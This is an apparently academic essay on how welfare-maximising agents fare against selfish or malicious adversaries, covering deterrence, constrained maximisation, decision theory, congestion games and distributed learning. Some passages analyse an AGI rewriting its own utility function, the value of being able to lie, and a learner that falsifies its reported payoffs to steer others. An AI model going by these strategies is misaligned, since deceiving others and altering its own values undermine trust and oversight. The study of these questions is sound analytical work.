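A welfare-maximiser can take future adversaries into account without changing its values. If refusing one serious threat loses 50 units of welfare and giving in loses 4, it should refuse if this would save it from giving in at least twelve more times. This works only if later adversaries observe the refusal and expect the agent to refuse again. Reputation gives little protection against a threat that is rare, secret, or so large that no number of avoided later losses could outweigh it.

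The agent could also adopt a rule never to pay. Smart would call this "rule worship". He argues that someone who follows a rule because it promotes happiness has no good reason to follow it when breaking it would clearly produce more. He also draws on the philosopher David Lyons's argument that a rule should be changed to allow any exception that would have the best consequences. With enough exceptions, following the rule leads to the same acts as judging each case on its merits.

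Smart's argument works less well against a rule meant to influence adversaries. If the agent changes "never pay" to "never pay unless the threat is serious", adversaries will make serious threats. The exception improves the result once a threat has been made, but it makes threats more common. Smart could still reply that a rule can't force the agent to obey it, so the agent needs some reason to follow the rule when a serious threat comes.

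### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

David Gauthier tried to give such a reason in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that rational agents would become "constrained maximisers", who keep a fair and mutually beneficial agreement even when breaking it would serve them better, as long as they expect others to keep it too. They simply maximise their own utility when dealing with anyone else.

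In the example game, two selfish constrained maximisers who recognise each other cooperate and get 5 each, whereas ordinary selfish players get 2 each. A constrained maximiser defects against an opponent it expects to defect, so it is exploited only when it wrongly expects its opponent to cooperate.

Recognising other people's dispositions is therefore essential. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, and any two of them recognise each other with probability r. An ordinary maximiser exploits a constrained one with probability e, and otherwise both players defect. Constrained maximisers then do better than ordinary ones only if r is more than about 2.7 times e. If ordinary maximisers succeed 20% of the time, constrained ones must recognise each other at least 53% of the time.

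Gauthier's solution doesn't work as well for a welfare-maximiser with λ = 1. Two selfish players can agree to cooperate because each expects only 2 without an agreement. A selfish adversary facing a welfare-maximiser already expects 8, so it has no reason to accept 5. The agent could give the adversary 3 in return for cooperating, which would raise the total to 10 but leave the adversary with 8 and the agent with only 2. To get a better deal, the agent would have to convince the adversary that it will defect unless they reach an agreement, and W gives it no reason to do so.

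### Kavka and Parfit on rational irrationality

Gregory Kavka examined this kind of problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), with nuclear deterrence in mind. In the retaliation example, suppose an adversary is certain to attack an agent that won't retaliate, but has only a 10% chance of attacking one that intends to. The agent's expected loss is 50 without the intention and 8.5 with it, since it then has a 10% chance of losing 85 (50 from the attack and 35 from the retaliation).

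Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. But a rational and morally good agent can't simply form the intention to retaliate, because it knows it would have decisive reasons not to when the time came. It may therefore have a moral reason to corrupt itself by becoming the kind of agent that would retaliate.

Bluffing would be better still if it worked, since the agent would deter the adversary without ever having to retaliate. But an adversary that understands the agent well enough to know it maximises welfare is likely to see through the bluff.

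In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes an armed robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, then tells the robber to go ahead and kill them because he loves them. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain from making them.

Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit denied that this makes the man's behaviour under its influence rational. Gauthier disagreed, holding that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit made a similar distinction in morality, arguing that someone can act wrongly from motives that it would have been wrong to give up. He called this "blameless wrongdoing".

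On Parfit's view, the welfare-maximiser would be right to turn itself into an agent that retaliates, but it would be wrong to retaliate if the attack, which had a 10% chance of happening, took place. This seems the more natural description, since by then retaliation can only do harm. Whichever view is right, deterrence depends on whether the adversary believes the agent will retaliate.

### Decision theories that choose policies

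Some decision theorists have tried to avoid the need for drugs and self-corruption. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other people's predictions of the agent. In other theories, the agent chooses the best policy in advance and follows that policy regardless of what the agent later learns.

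A welfare-maximising agent that chooses between general policies compares giving in to every threat with refusing every threat. If adversaries can predict its policy and threaten only those who give in, it chooses to refuse. It still refuses if a threat comes anyway, even though giving in would then do less harm.

Refusing to pay works only if adversaries predict well. Suppose an adversary predicts whether each agent would pay, threatens only those it expects to pay, and always carries out its threat if it isn't paid. If its predictions are right with probability a, an agent that refuses loses 50(1 − a) on average and one that pays loses 4a. Refusing is the better policy only if a is above about 93%.

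The best response also depends on why the adversary makes threats. Refusal can't deter an adversary that would threaten and attack regardless of the agent's policy, so giving in does less harm. But if the agent gives in to such adversaries, others have a reason to become like them or pretend to be. An adversary can also choose a policy, and if it commits to carrying out its threats while the agent commits to refusing them, the threatened harm occurs.

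In the example game, such a theory could help a welfare-maximiser raise the total from 8 to 10. If the agent can predict what the adversary will do, it can adopt the policy of cooperating only with a cooperator. An adversary that can read this policy gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it cooperates. If either side can't read the other, the agent must again choose between totals of 8 and 4.

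### Agents that change their own utility functions

An artificial agent might be able to alter itself, as the man in Parfit's example did with a drug, but permanently and in a way that others can check. Miller and colleagues argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) may change its own utility function to bargain better, but only if it expects the change to serve its existing goals. For most such changes, the AGI would also have to care how other agents treat it, and those agents would have to be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

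Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may not get the same benefit from pretending to change its goals as from actually changing them, because other agents may be responding to the utility function itself. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot someone unless that person's utility function changes, so pretending would not work.

A welfare-maximiser could protect itself from extortion by giving itself a large penalty for paying. If the penalty were 100 units, refusing would be its best act even when it was certain to lose 50. It could make its threats credible by adding a desire for revenge worth more than the 35 units that retaliation costs. With the probabilities in the deterrence example, this would reduce its expected loss from 50 to 8.5, as measured by its original W. (A designer could also build in such preferences from the start.)

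These changes can go wrong in several ways. First, blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An opponent that refuses to take less than $80 seems close to blackmailing the agent, but one that asks for $50 does not, and neither does a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment. An agent that refuses too broadly will lose ordinary trades and may be unable to buy off an enemy when that would be worthwhile. Demanding $80 can also backfire if the other agent does the same, as in the clashing commitments that Clifton describes.

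The agent can also hurt itself by becoming unable to lie. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so attackers will take silence as a sign of weakness, and the agent will lose its castle half the time. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, attackers will ignore what it tells them and always raid the fields. If the agent loses 50 when its castle is destroyed and 10 when its fields are raided, it loses 25 on average if it can't lie and only 10 if it can.

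If an agent can change its utility function, concern for its reputation also gives it less reason to keep a promise, because it can break the promise and then win back trust by visibly making itself honest. Other agents will suspect that such a change is fake or temporary, since the agent would do even better by appearing to change and later reverting to its old goals.

A series of changes to an agent's values can defeat its original purpose even if each change seems worthwhile to the agent at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and both adopt a utility function that values the two products equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They accept because, by their current values, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, and so the agent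 that originally wanted only paperclips ends up opposed to them.

It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that was a loss by its original utility function. But that would make it a less trustworthy ally, because the thumbtack maximiser would know that its partner could still reject changes that conflicted with the old goal. A welfare-maximiser that gives itself a desire for revenge faces the same choice. If it can still return to W, adversaries can expect it to do so before it retaliates, and if it can't, it will retaliate even when retaliation only does harm.

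Miller and colleagues support their predictions with examples rather than experiments or a general model. They leave aside the choice of decision theory, though they say it probably matters for blackmail. An agent that already chose policies as functional decision theory recommends might have less need to rewrite its goals, provided its adversaries could verify how it makes decisions.

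## What happens to total welfare when only some players maximise it

Exploitation and extortion need only two parties, but a road network may have thousands of drivers, some of whom want to minimise everyone's delay while the rest care only about their own. Game theorists often use traffic to study such mixed groups because they can calculate how much delay each choice adds.

### Pigou's two roads

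The simplest example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers have to get from one town to another, and each can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road's travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half the drivers use it.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so selfish drivers all use it and each spends an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would spend an hour and half 30 minutes. Counting all the traffic as one unit, the total travel time is 1 hour when everyone is selfish and 0.75 hours at best. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total.

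Now suppose 20% of the drivers want to minimise total travel time. Researchers call these drivers altruists, and they are welfare-maximisers with λ = 1 towards every other driver. If a share x of the traffic is on the narrow road, an altruist counts 2x against that road, x for her own travel time and x for the delay she causes everyone else. She counts 1 against the wide road, where she delays nobody. The selfish 80% stay on the narrow road, so 2x is at least 1.6 and the altruists all take the wide road. The total travel time is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84.

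The altruists, a fifth of the drivers, have achieved almost two-thirds of the possible saving, but all of it goes to the selfish drivers, who now spend 48 minutes on the road while the altruists still spend an hour. The altruists are no worse off than if everyone were selfish, whereas the welfare-maximiser in the example game gets 0 instead of 2. But each altruist could save 12 minutes by joining the selfish drivers. If half the drivers were altruists, total travel time would reach its minimum of 0.75, and the altruists would spend twice as long on the road as everyone else.

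Less concern for others would have the same effect. A driver who gives other people's delay a weight of λ treats the delay on the narrow road as (1 + λ)x. With 80% of the traffic already on that road, she takes the wide road if λ is above 0.25.

### When altruists improve the worst case

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, extend this result to a limited number of players who each choose one of several links. Every player can use every link, and the cost of a link rises in a straight line with the number of players on it. If a share α of the players are altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

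(4 − 2α)/(3 − α).

This limit falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.29 with 20%, 1.2 with 50% and 1 when everyone is an altruist. On Pigou's roads, 20% altruists give a ratio of 0.84/0.75, or 1.12, which is below the limit of 1.29.

The proof depends on how altruists respond to crowding. Suppose an altruist is on a link with more players than it would have in the best arrangement. Some other link must then have too few, and she can move there without raising the total cost. At equilibrium, the links that altruists use are therefore no more crowded than in some best arrangement. Any waste comes from links that only selfish players use, where the usual limit of 4/3 applies. As the number of altruists grows, those links can account for less of the total cost.

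The result assumes that nobody chooses at random. Suppose ten players choose among ten identical links, and each player's cost is the number of players on their link, including themselves. If they spread out, the total cost is 10. If each picks a link at random, each expects to share it with 0.9 others, so the expected total is 19. Choosing at random is an equilibrium even if all ten are altruists, because the other nine are equally likely to be on any link, so no player can lower the expected total by switching. Like Regan's Whiff and Poof, these players share an aim but lack a way to co-ordinate.

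### How altruists can make traffic worse

On other networks, making some drivers altruistic can increase total travel time. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, gives an example with three roads, one of which half the drivers can't use. In a version with simple numbers, the traffic is as follows.

| Road | Cost to each driver | Who can use it | Traffic if all are selfish | Traffic if the restricted half are altruists |
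|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Everyone | None | Restricted half |
| 2 | Twice its share of the traffic | Everyone | Restricted half | Unrestricted half |
| 3 | 1 | Unrestricted half only | Unrestricted half | None |

If everyone is selfish, each driver's trip takes 1 unit of time and the total is 1, the lowest possible. If the restricted half become altruists, they count road 2 as taking 2 units, 1 for their own trip and 1 for the delay each of them causes others. Road 1 also takes 2, so they are willing to switch to it. If they all do, selfish drivers on road 3 move to road 2 until it is as slow as before. The altruists' trips now take 2 and the selfish drivers' trips still take 1, so the total rises to 1.5 and nobody is better off.

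With these numbers the altruists are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, so they might not move. But if road 1 took 1.9, they would prefer it, and the only equilibrium would have a total of 1.45.

The altruists mistakenly treat the other drivers' choices as fixed. If everyone else stayed where they are, an altruist who returned to road 2 would add a delay of 1 for others. But the extra traffic would push selfish drivers back to road 3, which never gets slower, so nobody would end up worse off. A planner who controlled the altruists and anticipated this response would keep them on road 2. Such planning is called Stackelberg routing, and research on it has produced good results for simple networks and bad ones for complex networks.

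Brown also calculates the most harm altruists can do in networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side, provided each added driver slows a road at least as much as the previous one did. If the travel time on each road is a polynomial in its traffic with a highest power of p, making some drivers altruists can multiply total travel time by at most 1 + p/2. This limit is 1.5 when travel time rises linearly with traffic and 3 when it rises with the fourth power. The worst case occurs when half the drivers are altruists, and the possible harm disappears as their share approaches zero or one. In the linear case, if 20% of drivers are altruists, they can add at most 20% to total travel time.

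Partial altruism can produce a higher total travel time than complete selfishness on the same network, and its worst case can also exceed the worst case for selfish drivers. On networks where travel time rises linearly with traffic, selfish drivers never produce more than 4/3 of the lowest possible total, while the half-altruistic population in Brown's example produces 1.5 times the lowest total. Brown shows that for any mixture of selfish and altruistic drivers, travel times can rise steeply enough with traffic for this to happen.

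On Pigou's roads, where every driver can use both, altruists never raise total travel time. Brown cites earlier work showing that this holds for any set of parallel roads, as long as every driver can use all of them. In more complicated networks, altruists can raise total travel time even when every driver can use every road.

Road tolls carry the same danger. If a toll equals the cost of the delay a driver causes, a selfish driver will choose as an altruist would. But if some drivers ignore the toll, only some drivers act like altruists, and the toll can make traffic worse.

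### When every player minimises the total

If all drivers are altruists and there are so many that no single driver noticeably affects traffic, the equilibrium has the lowest possible total travel time on any network. This is not guaranteed with only a few players, and Chen and colleagues give a three-player counterexample.

Each of three players chooses a short route, with one major link and one minor link, or a long route, with two major links and one minor link. Each player on a major link incurs a cost of twice the number of players using it, and each player on a minor link incurs a cost equal to the number using it. The short routes don't overlap, so if all the players take their short routes, each has a cost of 3 and the total is 9. If they all take their long routes, each major link carries two players. Each player then has a cost of 4 on each of two major links and 1 on a minor link,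 which adds up to 9, and the total is 27.

Yet three altruists can get stuck on the long routes. If one switches, her own cost falls from 9 to 8, but another player's rises from 9 to 10. The total stays at 27, so she has no reason to switch. If two switched together, the total would fall to 21, and if all three did, it would fall to 9.

Selfish players would avoid the problem. For each of them, the short route never costs more than 8 and the long route never costs less than 9, so they all take the short route and reach the best total. The altruist stays on her route because she counts the harm that switching would do to someone else, although that harm would disappear if the others switched too.

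In games with straight-line costs where every player gives each of the others a weight of λ, the worst possible ratio, called the price of anarchy, is (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ). It rises from 5/2 when all players are selfish (λ = 0) to 3 when all are altruists (λ = 1). Caragiannis and colleagues established the formula as an upper limit, and Chen and colleagues' game reaches it.

Unequal concern can be more damaging. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) shows that the worst ratio is 17/3, or about 5.7, when players may care about some people more than others but never more than about themselves. If a player can care more about someone else than about herself, the ratio has no limit.

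But altruism can improve the best equilibrium. When everyone minimises the total, the arrangement with the lowest total is always an equilibrium, because nobody can lower it further. Selfish players may have no equilibrium that good. Chen and colleagues find that with straight-line costs, the best equilibrium has a total of at most 2/(1 + λ) times the minimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as λ rises from 0 to 1. Altruists therefore have more to gain than selfish players from an organiser who can tell them which equilibrium to aim for.

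Chen and colleagues show that the price of anarchy for altruists has no upper limit in games where players share the cost of facilities. Suppose ten people use a facility that costs 100 when another that costs 1 would serve them just as well, and the users of each facility split its cost. A selfish user pays 10 and would leave at once to pay 1. An altruist who left alone would raise the total cost from 100 to 101, because the other nine would keep the expensive facility open. Ten altruists could therefore stay there however much it cost.

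These results don't contradict the improvement on simple links, because how much one altruist can achieve alone depends on the setting. On simple links, an altruist on an overcrowded link can relieve it by moving. In the three-player game and at the expensive facility, the total falls only if several people move. On Brown's three roads, an altruist can make space by moving, but selfish drivers fill it.

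### A malicious opponent on the roads

Selfish drivers slow others down only as a side effect. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) replaces them with an opponent who wants to slow the others down. One side controls most of the traffic and minimises its own drivers' total travel time. The opponent controls the remaining share, α, and tries to maximise that same total, whatever happens to its own drivers, so the game is zero-sum.

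On Pigou's roads, an opponent with 20% of the traffic sends all of it down the narrow road, since extra traffic on the wide road delays nobody. The first side's best reply is to split its 80% equally between the roads. The narrow road then takes 0.6 hours, and the first side's total travel time is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64. If one planner had controlled all the traffic and minimised total travel time, the first side's proportional share would have been 80% of 0.75, or 0.6. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the ratio of 0.64 to 0.6, about 1.07, the cost of malice.

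For any set of parallel roads with straight-line costs, the cost of malice is provably at most 1 + α/2, where α is the opponent's share of the traffic. For an opponent with 20% of the traffic, that is 1.1. The first side can guarantee this without predicting the opponent's moves, by working out the best plan for all the traffic and sending the same proportion of its own drivers down each road. The true maximum may be lower, because in the examples where this plan does worst, the first side has a better one.

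The first side gives the opponent's drivers no weight, as a welfare-maximiser with λ = 0 would. If it gave them equal weight on Pigou's roads, it would put 30% of all the traffic on the narrow road instead of 40%. That would lower everyone's total cost from 0.76 to 0.75 by speeding up the drivers sent to obstruct the first side, but it would raise the first side's own cost from 0.64 to 0.65.

More surprisingly, the opponent can do no more harm than it would by routing its traffic selfishly. Adding traffic to a road hurts the first side most when many of its drivers are there and the road slows down quickly. When the first side spreads out its drivers to minimise their total travel time, it is most exposed on the roads that would otherwise be fastest. Selfish drivers choose those same roads, so the opponent can do the most damage without sacrificing its own drivers' time.

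"Selfishly" here means as selfish drivers would behave if they had the roads to themselves. Real selfish drivers would also react to the first side's traffic, and so might choose differently. On Pigou's roads they would choose the narrow road in both cases, because it is always faster.

The equivalence depends on both the straight-line costs and the simple layout. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a case with two roads and curved costs in which the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. On more complicated networks, malice can do much more harm than selfishness. Suppose ten identical roads run side by side, each with a cost equal to its share of the traffic, and an extra route passes along all ten in turn. No selfish driver would take it, but a malicious opponent with 20% of the traffic can send its whole share that way and slow every road at once. The first side's cost per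 driver rises from 0.1 to 0.28, so the cost of malice is 2.8. With 100 roads it would be 20.8.

### The price and windfall of malice

An agent may not know which of the other players are malicious. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) models each player as having a known probability of being malicious and otherwise being selfish. Gairing divides the average cost to the selfish players at the worst equilibrium by the lowest average cost possible if nobody were malicious. Dividing this ratio by the ordinary price of anarchy gives the price of malice, which Moscibroda and colleagues introduced in a study of computer viruses.

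If all players are equally likely to be malicious and costs rise linearly, the price of malice grows roughly in proportion to the expected number of malicious players. When five are expected, the worst equilibrium costs between 7 and 9 times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times when there are none. Dividing by 2.5 gives a price of malice between 2.8 and 3.6.

But a small chance of malice can also help, an effect researchers call the windfall of malice. One example is the three-player game with short and long routes, changed so that every link delays each user by 1 for every player on it. Three selfish players can now get stuck on the long routes with a delay of 5 each, because a player who switched alone would still face a delay of 5. If they all took the short routes, each would face a delay of only 2. This is the standard example of a price of anarchy of 5/2.

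Gairing gives each player a small probability, p, of being malicious and an extra option of using every link at once, which a malicious player always takes. A selfish player expects more disruption on a long route than on a short one because it has more links. If the other players take the long routes when selfish, a selfish player expects a delay of 5 + 4p on the long route and 5 + p on the short one, so she prefers the short route for any p above zero. At the only equilibrium, all the selfish players take the short routes and each expects a delay of 2 + 4p. A 1% chance of malice therefore reduces the delay at the worst equilibrium from 5 to 2.04.

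The malicious players do harm in the ordinary way, by adding traffic. The benefit comes entirely from breaking a tie between two routes.

### Whether players would reach the worst equilibria

Such a small change can remove the worst equilibrium, which suggests that players might rarely reach it in the first place. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the standard examples behind the figure of 5/2 in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. To reach that figure, the games must leave each player exactly indifferent between a good choice and a bad one. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the resulting equilibria are unstable, so players move away from these equilibria as they gradually shift towards choices that are better for them.

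The three-player game shows why. Suppose all three players take their long routes, at a cost of 5 each, and then one switches to the short route. Her cost stays at 5, but each of the others can now lower their own cost by 2 by following her, and once one does, the third has a reason to switch too. The short route never has a higher cost than the long one, and its expected cost is lower whenever there is any chance that another player will take the short route.

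Piliouras and colleagues argue that even if a slight change in costs made each player lose a little by leaving the bad equilibrium, players would reach it only from a negligible range of starting points. They conclude that worst-case figures such as 5/2 are too pessimistic for players who learn from experience.

Their proofs concern selfish players, but the altruists' game with a total of 27 has the same weakness. One altruist can switch to the short route without changing the total, and a second switch then lowers it from 27 to 21. Altruists who occasionally tried the other route when doing so left the total unchanged would soon reach a total of 9. The ratio of 3 is therefore weak evidence that a group of welfare-maximisers would do badly in practice.

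The expensive facility is a more serious problem. If only one altruist leaves it, the total rises from 100 to 101, so an altruist who experiments learns to go back. If each of the ten starts with less than about a 37% chance of choosing the cheap facility, each does better by choosing the expensive one, and they all gradually learn to do so. The criticism also doesn't apply to Brown's three roads when road 1 costs 1.9, because the bad equilibrium is then the only one. If too many selfish drivers move onto road 2, some return to road 3, and the altruists still prefer road 1.

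Learning can also produce results worse than any equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues consider large populations of drivers who react strongly to the delays they experience. Suppose there are two identical roads, and such drivers all take one, find the other empty, and switch to it the next day. If they keep doing this and the delay on each road is its traffic raised to the power p, their total delay is 2ᵖ times what it would be if they split evenly. With p = 4, that is 16 times the optimum, although the only equilibrium is the even split.

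Piliouras and colleagues also object to the ratio itself. Suppose both of Pigou's roads end in the same one-hour stretch of motorway. Every driver's journey takes an hour longer, but nobody's best choice changes. Selfish drivers now produce a total of 2 and the optimum is 1.75, so the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 1.14, although the drivers still waste 0.25. Harsanyi pointed out that a utilitarian needs to compare differences in utility, not levels, so a welfare-maximiser deciding whether to intervene should look at the 0.25 and ignore the ratio.

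## Calculating welfare when the adversary's utilities are hidden

An adversary's gains and losses are usually harder to measure than the time a driver spends on the road, so the agent has to estimate them from what the adversary does and says. The adversary controls both and can choose them to influence the agent's calculation.

### What the adversary's choices leave open

Suppose the agent watches a selfish adversary choose between gambles on the four outcomes of the example game. The agent can infer that the adversary's utilities are in the ratio 8:5:2:0, but not whether they are 8, 5, 2 and 0 or 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

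The starting point of the scale doesn't affect the agent's choice, but the size of the units does. If each unit of the adversary's payoff represents m units of welfare, then

W = (agent's payoff) + λ × m × (adversary's payoff).

With λ = 1 and an adversary that always defects, the agent should cooperate if m is above 1/3 and defect if it is below. The agent can't tell which is the case from the adversary's choices, however many it observes. It needs to make an interpersonal comparison based on other evidence, such as how closely the adversary resembles beings the agent understands better.

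Asking the adversary doesn't help, because it gets 8 if the agent believes m is above 1/3 and 2 otherwise. It therefore has a reason to claim high stakes whether or not its stakes are high.

A designer could avoid this problem by scoring each party's outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The agent could then always calculate a total, but only by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake. A thief's gain from stealing a patient's medicine would exactly cancel the patient's loss, and an agent with λ = 1 would have no reason to protect the patient.

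### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) created the standard model of an opponent with unknown aims. One of its examples is a price war between two firms that don't know each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on through endless further levels of beliefs about beliefs.

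Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game starts. The lottery gives each player a "type", which fixes both the player's payoffs and what the player knows about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the lottery's probabilities. The players are then uncertain only about the lottery's result, as card players are about each other's hands, and game theorists already had methods for analysing games with that kind of uncertainty.

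Suppose the adversary in the example game is either a high-stakes type with m = 1 or a low-stakes type with m = 0.1. A welfare-maximiser with λ = 1 should cooperate if the expected value of m is above 1/3, so it should cooperate if it assigns the high-stakes type a probability of more than about 26%. The model doesn't include a way to estimate that probability. Observing a hundred rounds of defection wouldn't change it, because both types always defect.

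The agent can learn more when the types behave differently. If the agent cooperates, a selfish adversary defects and a partner that matches the agent's choices cooperates, so one round may be enough to tell them apart. But a patient selfish adversary might cooperate for a while to win the agent's trust.

Harsanyi mostly assumes that the players' beliefs are consistent, meaning that they could all have come from the same lottery. This assumption resembles the common prior in Aumann's theorem, and it is just as doubtful when two parties know little about each other. Harsanyi also extended his theory to inconsistent beliefs and worked through an example of how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs.

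### A learning rule that finds the highest total

A group might be able to maximise total utility even if no member knows the others' utilities. Engineers would like wind farms to work this way. Each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it, so the settings that give one turbine the most power may reduce the farm's total. Nobody has an accurate model of these effects, and each turbine's controller may have data only on that turbine's setting and power.

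*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a rule that works with only this information. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A small number, ε, controls how often players experiment and how choosy they are. Each player is either content or discontent, and remembers a baseline action and the payoff that came with it.

A content player repeats its baseline action but very rarely tries another. If nothing changes, it stays content. If its action or payoff changes, it accepts the new payoff, u, with probability ε^(1−u) and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent player chooses an action at random each round until it accepts a payoff, again with probability ε^(1−u), so players are more likely to accept high payoffs than low ones.

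*On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs happen to be those of the example game divided by ten, with A for cooperation and B for defection. If ε is 0.01, a player accepts payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 with probabilities of about 40%, 10%, 2.5% and 1% respectively. When both players are discontent, the probability that they both accept the result is 1% (10% × 10%) if they happen to cooperate, 0.4% if only one defects and 0.06% if both defect.

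Multiplying the players' probabilities adds their exponents, so the chance that everyone accepts an outcome depends only on the total payoff. Once everyone is content, the group moves only after an experiment, and experiments are equally rare at every outcome. The group therefore spends more time at outcomes with higher totals. With ε at 0.01, the players are 2.5 times as likely to both accept mutual cooperation as to both accept a particular player's lone defection, and with ε at one in a million they are about 16 times as likely. As ε approaches zero, the group spends almost all its time at the highest total.

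Marden and colleagues' proof requires that the players can't be split into two groups, one of which has no effect on the other. It doesn't require the outcome with the best total to be a Nash equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma that outcome isn't one. *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (2010) describes a related rule that selects an efficient equilibrium where one exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, that would be mutual defection.

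### One player who ignores the rule

The guarantee assumes that every player follows the rule. Shah and Marden ask what happens if one doesn't. They start with two kinds of deviant that aren't trying to gain anything and could be faulty machines.

The first adversary chooses at random in every round. The other players' payoffs keep changing for no reason they can see, so they never stay content. In the long run the group visits every combination of actions equally often, which in the prisoner's dilemma gives an average total payoff of 0.75 instead of 1. Some kinds of randomness are less damaging. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves that a rule of this kind still finds the highest total under independent random disturbances, but the proof assumes that every agent follows the rule.

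The second deviant always plays the same action. If it always cooperates, the learner learns that it gets 0.5 from cooperating and 0.8 from defecting, so it settles on defecting. Its rule was designed to maximise the total, but here the rule leads it to exploit an unconditional cooperator, and the total falls from 1 to 0.8. If the deviant always defects, the learner defects too, for a total of 0.4. A welfare-maximiser that knew the payoffs would have cooperated and raised the total to 0.8.

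In both cases the learner acts as a selfish player would. It had taken the other player's interests into account only because that player responded to bad payoffs by moving, and a player that never moves gives it no such reason.

Shah and Marden's first impossibility theorem extends this to every rule that uses only a player's own past actions and payoffs. No such rule can cope with a stubborn deviant in every game, even if it is designed only to maximise the total for the remaining players.

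The proof compares two games with three players, the third of whom is stubborn. In both games, the first player gets 0 from action A and 0.1 from action B, whatever the second player does. In one game, the second player can get 0.9 if the first chooses A, so the first should choose A and give up the 0.1. In the other, the second player would get 0 instead of 0.9, so the first should choose B. Because the first player's payoffs are the same in both games, no rule based only on those payoffs can give the right action in both.

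The theorem also covers the random deviant, but that case is nearly trivial, because someone who defects half the time prevents the group from settling on mutual cooperation whatever anyone else does.

### A player who distorts its own payoffs

A deviant can do better for itself by being harder to satisfy than by being stubborn, because Marden and colleagues' rule gives more influence to players who are harder to satisfy. Shah and Marden add a parameter, b, so that a player accepts a payoff u with probability ε^(b(1−u)). A player with twice everyone else's b accepts low payoffs less often, and the group ends up maximising a total in which that player's utility counts double. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation then scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the deviant's lone defection scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The group therefore settles on the lone defection, and the deviant gets 0.8 instead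 of 0.5.

Since b can't exceed 1, the others can prevent this by starting at the maximum. Shah and Marden then give the deviant a different rule, under which it spontaneously becomes discontent, more often when its payoff is low. Whenever it starts choosing at random again, it disturbs the others, and they all resume their search. In the long run the group settles only on outcomes that are best for the deviant.

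Their second impossibility theorem applies to any rule that leads to the highest total in every interdependent game when everyone follows it. For any such rule, there is a game in which a player can gain by switching to another rule. To prove this, they have the player who switches follow the original rule but replace each payoff it receives with a false one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this player treats 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01, and leaves 0 unchanged.

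| Deviant, other player | True payoffs | True total | Deviant's false payoff | Total the rule maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| A, B | 0, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B, A | 0.8, 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B, B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The other player sees exactly what it would see if the false payoffs were real. A rule that always finds the highest total must therefore lead the group to the outcome with a total of 0.90. In that outcome, the deviant defects, the other player cooperates, and the deviant gets its true maximum of 0.8.

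The deviant mainly has to understate how much it likes mutual cooperation. It could present that payoff as 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the payoff from its favourite outcome as 0.81 instead of 0.8. This would be enough, since its favourite outcome would then score 0.81 and the next best 0.80. The false payoffs also keep the four outcomes in their true order, so the deviant's choices between guaranteed outcomes wouldn't reveal the deception.

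If both players distort their payoffs as in the table, mutual cooperation scores only 0.04, while each outcome where only one player defects scores 0.9. Under Marden and colleagues' rule, they would spend about half their time in each of those two outcomes, and each would average 0.4. An honest player would get 0.5 against another honest player and 0 against a distorter. A distorter would get 0.8 against an honest player and 0.4 against another distorter. Choosing whether to be honest is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma.

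Both theorems apply only to players who see nothing but their own actions and payoffs. They also show only that each rule fails in some game, so a rule might still work well in the games an engineer cares about. Shah and Marden suggest that communication or co-ordination might make learning more robust, partly because players could then detect a player who deviates.

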